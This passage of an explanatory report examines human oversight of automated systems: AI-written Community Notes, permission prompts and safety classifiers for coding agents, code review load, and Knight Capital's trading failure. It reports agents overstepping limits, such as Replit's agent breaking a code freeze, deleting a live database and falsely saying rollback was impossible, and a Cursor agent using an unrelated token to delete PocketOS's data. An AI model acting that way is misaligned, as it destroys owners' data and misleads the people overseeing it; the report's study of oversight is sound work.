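| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

Once written, AI notes were not significantly faster than human notes in median time. They were much more likely to be rated helpful, but this doesn't show that AI would write better notes on the same posts, because AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned, and X gives larger quotas to accounts whose notes succeed. A helpful rating also measures agreement among raters, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

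In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum liked the AI notes more, yet X showed only 13% of them, against 18% of the human notes. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so where both wrote notes, the human note came first in 66% of cases. The AI notes then collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

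X has since given AI writers earlier access to posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that posts in the largest feed had a median age of about three hours in June 2026. In the smallest feed, which requires the most user requests, the median was ten hours. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown that month. The number of notes shown per day, from people and AI together, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

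Ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), submitted notes rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Some good notes therefore never get enough ratings to be shown. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only on the helpfulness score and found that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 69% got no further ratings from established raters after three days.

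To save raters' time, X's AI writer checks its notes' ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Its notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of the notes shown. Purnell suggests having raters review notes from writers with good records first, which could speed up those notes but would delay notes from newcomers.

The raters do catch a characteristic AI mistake: writing notes for posts that don't need them. They gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings of AI notes, more often than any other, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note would have passed a fact-check because it correctly identified a meme character's origin, but it missed that the post was a joke.

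### What waiting for agreement gains

Laprevotte estimated how showing notes sooner would affect their quality by replaying past ratings under a looser rule. The rule would show a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes X had already shown, with some safeguards. Notes that X also showed would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters whom X had shown notes at random rated the rule's additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time. Applying the rule only when each note's status locked added fewer notes, but raised that figure to 91.0%. About a third of the early additions no longer qualified by then. Waiting therefore improves quality, but a delay of up to two weeks would lose most of a note's value, so it may be better to show notes early and keep rechecking them.

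X already lets user ratings reverse a decision to show a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes shown between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Notes that disappear are not always bad. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer who urged more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. Ratings of "unhelpful" surged within an hour, and the note disappeared.

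Notes that win agreement tend to be accurate. A study cited by Miller and colleagues rated 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined as entirely accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues find that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the system, partly because a note explains what is wrong instead of just labelling a post false. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that showing more notes on divisive subjects could weaken that trust.

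The same requirement leaves many false claims uncorrected. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had shown only two of those 11. In a sample of 50 widely seen false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only five had a visible note, with a median delay of 46 hours. A note shown that late prevents less than 5% of reposts, according to Slaughter and colleagues' figures.

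### What a late note cannot undo

Counting reposts understates a note's value in one way, because later viewers see the correction along with the claim, even if the note doesn't reduce their number. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, the average noted post had about 2.7 million views two days after its note appeared. Their estimates imply that roughly 1.7 million of those views came before the note and 1 million after. Removing the post would have kept later viewers from seeing it, but would not have explained what was wrong with it.

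Earlier viewers may never learn of the correction unless they return to the post or hear about it elsewhere. Slaughter and colleagues point to evidence that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first. Some viewers will also have acted on the claim before the note appeared. False claims after the hurricanes encouraged people to refuse help from relief agencies and ignore their orders, and a note two days later can't make up for the lost time.

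## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

A command that deletes a database may do all its harm within minutes, so companies that sell coding agents have often required a person's approval before each command runs. A programmer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or moving a website. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands on the programmer's computer and uses the results to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer can approve the action, refuse it, or let commands of that kind run without approval in future.

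At this permission prompt, the programmer reviews each command in real time, acting as what Baum and Laux call a gate. The latency may be only seconds, but the catch rate depends on what the prompt shows and whether the programmer reads it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial tools show the raw command on a single line, which may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

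### From routine steps to a deleted database

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He described the session in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

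1. The agent ran Terraform, which had no record of the existing systems and began creating them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete them, and it began to do so.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. He didn't notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of his online course platform.
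4. The agent wrote that it would be cleaner to remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the platform's database, its network and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

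Grigorev doesn't say whether Claude Code asked his permission before running the last command. A one-line prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or all of a business's infrastructure. The danger came from unpacking an archive earlier, which also looks routine. He caught the first mistake because he saw a list of what Terraform was creating, and a list of what it was about to delete might have revealed the second.

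### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

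The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because the less obvious commands were harder for both to catch.

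Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many mostly harmless actions. But fatigue explains few of the misses, since testers would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands if they had kept up their early rate. Some of the decline may also be because people who click without reading are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

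### Would programmers do better on their own code?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to support a change that lets the agent run with fewer interruptions. A count of refusals leaves little room for interpretation, but the setting probably made people less careful, because the testers weren't risking their own code and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

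Programmers report taking more care when the stakes are higher. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. However, only 48% said they read prompts carefully in general. A third said that they skim, a fifth that they approve by default, and a third that they have become less careful over time.

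Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this difference remained after adjustment for how much they used agents.

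Two experiments by researchers outside Anthropic found much higher catch rates, though neither involved coding. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

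| Experiment | Unsafe or unauthorised requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

One likely reason for the gap is that people miss problems more often when they are rare, and in these two experiments every second or third request was bad. Some of Yan's participants may also have welcomed actions nobody had asked for. For example, 88% of those asked to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Working programmers may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but 45% or 60% looks optimistic because such commands are rare in real work. A better test would plant harmless decoys among the approval prompts programmers see during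 their own work.

The rows for Hossain and colleagues suggest that better prompts could help. People approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 43% when they also saw the exact details of the action. With the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt used the same facts to state the combined effect, they approved 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. This kind of prompt is meant for cases like Grigorev's, in which the harm depends on an earlier step.

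People took a median of 33 seconds to judge the fuller prompt, against 16 for the ordinary one. Over 100 prompts, that would add about 28 minutes. They also refused more legitimate requests with the fuller prompt (14% against 8%).

Anthropic's other comparison, between real sessions, is weaker evidence. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live production systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions in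 either mode.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are probably safe, but argues that the 97% approval rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Users who refuse 3% would be refusing about 30 commands for each dangerous one, mostly for reasons other than danger.

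People also reject plans for reasons other than safety. The plan prompt offers two ways to approve and a "No, keep planning" option, which lets the user tell the agent what to change, so much of the 39% may be ordinary revision. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for stepping in while an agent worked: 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% said its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach, which would make such figures easier to interpret.

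People may still read plans more carefully than command prompts, because a plan arrives before the work starts, describes what the agent intends to do, and requires one decision instead of dozens. People who ask for plans may also be more cautious or have harder tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, then compare how many notice it.

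Even careful review of a plan can't cover steps the agent adds later. In Grigorev's session, the agent switched to `terraform destroy` partway through the cleanup. Checkpoints during a task might let people catch such changes with fewer interruptions than a prompt for every command. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. These results don't show whether people would catch dangerous steps more often.

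### Asking people about only a few actions

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It has since become the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files and edit files inside the project without a check, while the classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Programmers can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions.

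If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts.

The classifier adds a check for the many users who had already stopped reviewing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

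The questions that do reach people are more likely to matter. In tests on 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At the invented rate of one dangerous command in 1,000, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands would block about five actions per 1,000, nearly one of them dangerous. If a person reviewed every blocked action, almost one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 under manual approval.

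People may still make the wrong decision about the actions they see. Yan tested this with a second group. A model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Cutting prompts by almost half therefore brought no sign of better decisions, though coding tools cut them by far more.

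OpenAI, another AI company, uses a similar arrangement in its coding agent, Codex. Most of the agent's work takes place in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and network connections it can use. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits, which otherwise stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

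| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Second agent approved | 713 |
| Second agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Second agent refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

People would have faced 720 prompts under manual approval instead of three. The second agent caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which Codex went beyond what the user wanted.

Some other products still vary human involvement by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs.

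### What the classifier can't know

A classifier can recognise a destructive command and still misjudge whether the user wanted it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on tasks whose instructions often didn't state the limits on what the agent could do. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

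| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results are far worse than Anthropic's 89%, mainly because the tasks were different. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8%, and the other two missed 20% to 26%. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Users may therefore prevent more errors by stating limits in the request than by answering approval prompts while the agent works.

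Anthropic found the same weakness when it tested the classifier on 52 real actions from its own records that went beyond what employees had wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes.

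When the classifier wrongly allows a command, a person may not find out until the work is finished. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 pm to 5 am. Under manual approval, he could have stopped each command before it ran, even if he was paying little attention. With automatic checks, an error missed early in that session could go unreviewed for seven hours or more, far too late to stop a command like `terraform destroy`.

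In his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant prompts. But he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. He prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

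### Production systems

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its earlier post describes the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The recommendation is compatible with the 13.6% result if people pay more attention to a few important commands than to many routine ones, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

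Some customers already work this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves automatic mode when a session touches live cloud systems, and checks each action by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set the classifier not to approve messages to other people, such as emails, because he doesn't want the agent to speak for him.

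After losing his database, Grigorev began reviewing every Terraform plan the agent proposes and running the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control, so that a command he wrongly approves is less likely to destroy the only copy of his data.

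## Reviewing an agent's work after it is done

Programmers can let an agent finish a task and read the result afterwards because most code does nothing until someone runs it. A wrong line in a file that nobody has run can wait a week for review without hurting anyone. Grigorev's `terraform destroy`, by contrast, took effect as soon as the agent ran it.

Programmers review an agent's finished work with version control, usually Git, which stores each saved version of the code and shows the differences between any two. The agent works on a separate copy, called a branch. When it finishes, it or the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Automatic tests run, and colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them, and approve the merge or ask for changes. If the company requires that approval, the reviewer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The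 review happens after the agent finishes its work but before the changes take effect.

Staged releases and rollbacks also limit the damage from errors that reviewers miss. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and watches for problems before giving it to everyone else. If something breaks, the company can use a rollback to restore the previous version, often within minutes.

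Waiting still means that users get the improvement later, and colleagues may change the same files in the meantime. But an error in the code usually does no harm until the code runs against live data, where it can alter records that a rollback won't restore, or leaves the organisation. Once a company has published a program, there are copies on machines it doesn't control. Open-source projects are an exception because their pull requests are usually public, so a password in one leaks before any reviewer opens it.

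The tests and the list of changed lines also make the agent's work easier to review. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a narrow coding agent with both may be easier to verify than a stronger model that clicks through someone's account.

### Twice as many pull requests, a smaller share with comments

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

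Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that adoption multiplied pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it.

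The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
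| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests about tripled, so the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little time for more detailed reviews, but it doesn't prove that they skimmed, because a reviewer can read good code carefully and have no comments.

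Review was also slower for AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for their first human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They then took about 20% longer to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The label wasn't assigned at random, so developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture.

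At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first saved change to merge. That figure then fell, but mainly because more changes skipped detailed human review. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge.

### Why the revert rate can hide missed errors

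A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even as people reviewed less. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it shows little more than that.

An error leads to a revert only if someone finds it and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. As an invented example, suppose 4% of pull requests contain a serious fault, people find half of those faults, and they revert a quarter of the ones they find. Reverts then equal 0.5% of pull requests. If faults double to 8% and people find only a quarter of them, reverts stay at 0.5%, but the share of pull requests with an undiscovered fault triples from 2% to 6%.

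Programmers often repair a fault with a new change because later work already depends on the faulty code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold in the study, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests by the same estimate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, but this comparison misses fixes by other people and faults that take longer to appear. Much of the added code dates from early 2026, so some of its faults may not have surfaced by April.

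Reverts can also happen for reasons unrelated to errors. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome because a team may undo a change during a redesign.

### Many merges within six minutes

Human review has also declined in other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a second person, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the others. AI use often leaves no trace, so the pull requests counted as having none probably include some AI-written code.

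Many agents' pull requests merge too quickly for much review on the site. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, though some of those comments came from bots or from the author. A programmer may have read the code before opening the pull request, so a six-minute merge isn't always careless. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who didn't own the code got their pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

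*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, the opposite of He and colleagues' result, although the differences were negligible. One likely reason the results differ is that agents' pull requests were smaller than people's in that study but larger at He and colleagues' company. Another is that many open-source owners can merge their own agent's work without waiting for anyone.

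Some waiting times reflect what software does rather than how soon people review the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines code changes that agents proposed to make programs run faster. The median time was 1.2 hours to merge an accepted change and 24.3 hours to close a rejected one. But 37% of the rejected changes were closed within a day without any human comment, and the coding agent Devin closed many of its own after a week of inactivity, so a long delay may mean that nobody reviewed the change.

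Reviewers now use AI to cope with the load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. None of these studies measured the catch rate, the share of faults that human reviewers found. Researchers could measure it by planting known faults in pull requests, as Biro did with drafted replies to patients, and removing them before release.

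### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Pull request review offers no protection if the agent can access the live database directly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit when its agent deleted his production database. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The main events are described in SaaStr's account and in Lemkin's posts, which The Register collected in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

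1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission. He repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.
2. On the ninth day of the project, he found that the agent had deleted the live database, with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to the agent's messages, quoted in Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, it had run the command `npm run db:push` when the database appeared to be empty.
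3. The agent's messages also stated that a rollback was impossible and that every earlier version of the database was gone.
4. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had in fact worked.
5. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" that day. He promised a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reports.

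Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Heise mentions a backup that could be imported. Heise also describes the app as a demonstration that held real data, and reports that about 100 hours of work were lost.

The freeze was only a request in a chat. The agent kept its existing access to the database, and Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of his app shared that database. Nobody had a chance to review the command before it took effect.

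The false message about the rollback could have made the loss permanent, because an owner who believed it would have stopped trying. It could have kept the owner from carrying out the decision, which is the last part of latency. After a failure, people should check recovery options with the provider, not the agent. They should be equally cautious about the agent's explanation that it "panicked", since that is generated text and not a log of what caused the command.

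Replit began separating development databases from live ones, a change that Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. By default, the agent could now reach only the development database. Replit also improved its restore function, began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and gave the agent access to the recovery documentation. Masad said the agent had lacked the proper internal documents, TechTarget reports. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

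### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written about a day later. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a login detail didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database.

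Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed. He spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

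Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware confirms. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups, which is probably where the data came from. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. PocketOS wasn't the only customer affected. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent.

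PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane complained that every Railway token could do anything, including delete live data. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

For both PocketOS and Grigorev, repairing the error took far longer than noticing it. According to Grigorev's timeline on alexeyondata, Amazon confirmed at about 12:30 am, half an hour after he paid for faster support, that it had a copy. The database was back at about 10 pm. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all recovered data that had at first seemed lost. But owners whose cases attract publicity may get unusual help, so these cases can't show how often deleted data is recovered.

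### What must exist before the mistake

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that two actions can look equally simple to an agent but differ in how much they affect and how easily people can reverse them. The table lists actions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | Repair | What must exist beforehand | What the repair can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
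| Local edits | Return to a saved version | A version saved before the agent started | Unsaved work and files outside version control |
| Merged code | Revert the change and release again | The previous version, ready to run | Effects of the code while it was live |
| Database writes | Restore the database to an earlier moment | Frequent backups or a continuous log of changes | Correct entries made since that moment, unless someone adds them again |
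| Deleted backups | Use another copy | A copy the agent's credentials can't reach, or a delay before deletion | Anything newer than the surviving copy |
| Sent messages | Cancel before delivery, or send a correction | A delay before sending, or a record of who received what | What people did after reading the message |
| Leaked secrets | Cancel the password or key | A list of keys and where they are used, and a quick way to replace them | Information that someone has already copied |

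The order isn't strict. A leaked key does no harm if its owner cancels it before anyone uses it, but a company can't take back a leaked customer list. Keys that expire quickly and open only one system limit the damage even if nobody notices the leak. Merged code can also belong in a lower row if it deletes records or sends emails, because reverting it only stops further damage.

A database error takes more work to repair the later it is discovered. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour (an invented figure) and repairs an error by restoring its database to the moment before it happened. Staff then have to re-enter about 33 orders if someone noticed the error after ten minutes, or 4,800 if it took a day.

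Many repairs also have a deadline. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can restore a live database to any moment in the past 7 days on one plan and 28 days on the others. Damage found after 30 days can't be undone this way on any plan. Under Railway's 48-hour rule, a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before a team that works weekdays would notice it. The delay before a deletion becomes final therefore needs to be longer than the longest gap between checks.

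Replit restores an app's database and code separately, so after an error that affects both, someone has to match the two versions. A team can practise this on a spare copy before it gives an agent access to the live system. The practice would also show whether the backups work and how long a restore takes.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review. Companies could sensibly base that decision on how easily a mistake could be repaired. Tests and the ability to roll back are enough for a change to the wording of a web page, but a person should first review any change that alters the structure of a live database or handles passwords, even if it is only two lines long.

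## Knight Capital and Citigroup: stopping trading orders in real time

A company can often restore a deleted database from a copy, but a broker that buys shares by mistake has to sell them at the market price unless an exchange cancels the trades. People also can't approve each trade first. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A person approving one trade a second would have needed 46 days without a break to get through them.

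People therefore oversee trading programs in other ways. Before trading starts, they set limits on the price, size and number of orders, and software blocks any order that breaks a limit. During trading, they watch positions and alerts. In an emergency, they use a kill switch, which cancels orders that haven't yet traded. Baum and Laux would call the limits anticipatory involvement. The alerts and the kill switch allow real-time review, but they help only if someone notices the problem and acts.

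### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

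In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete. A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check. On that server, an order for the new programme would start Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

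The first warning came at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, when a Knight system began emailing staff an error message that included the words "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Someone who understood the message could have fixed the server before it made any bad trades. But the message was easy to dismiss, because it listed as disabled a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier.

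When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. By the time Knight stopped them, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### The fix that spread the fault

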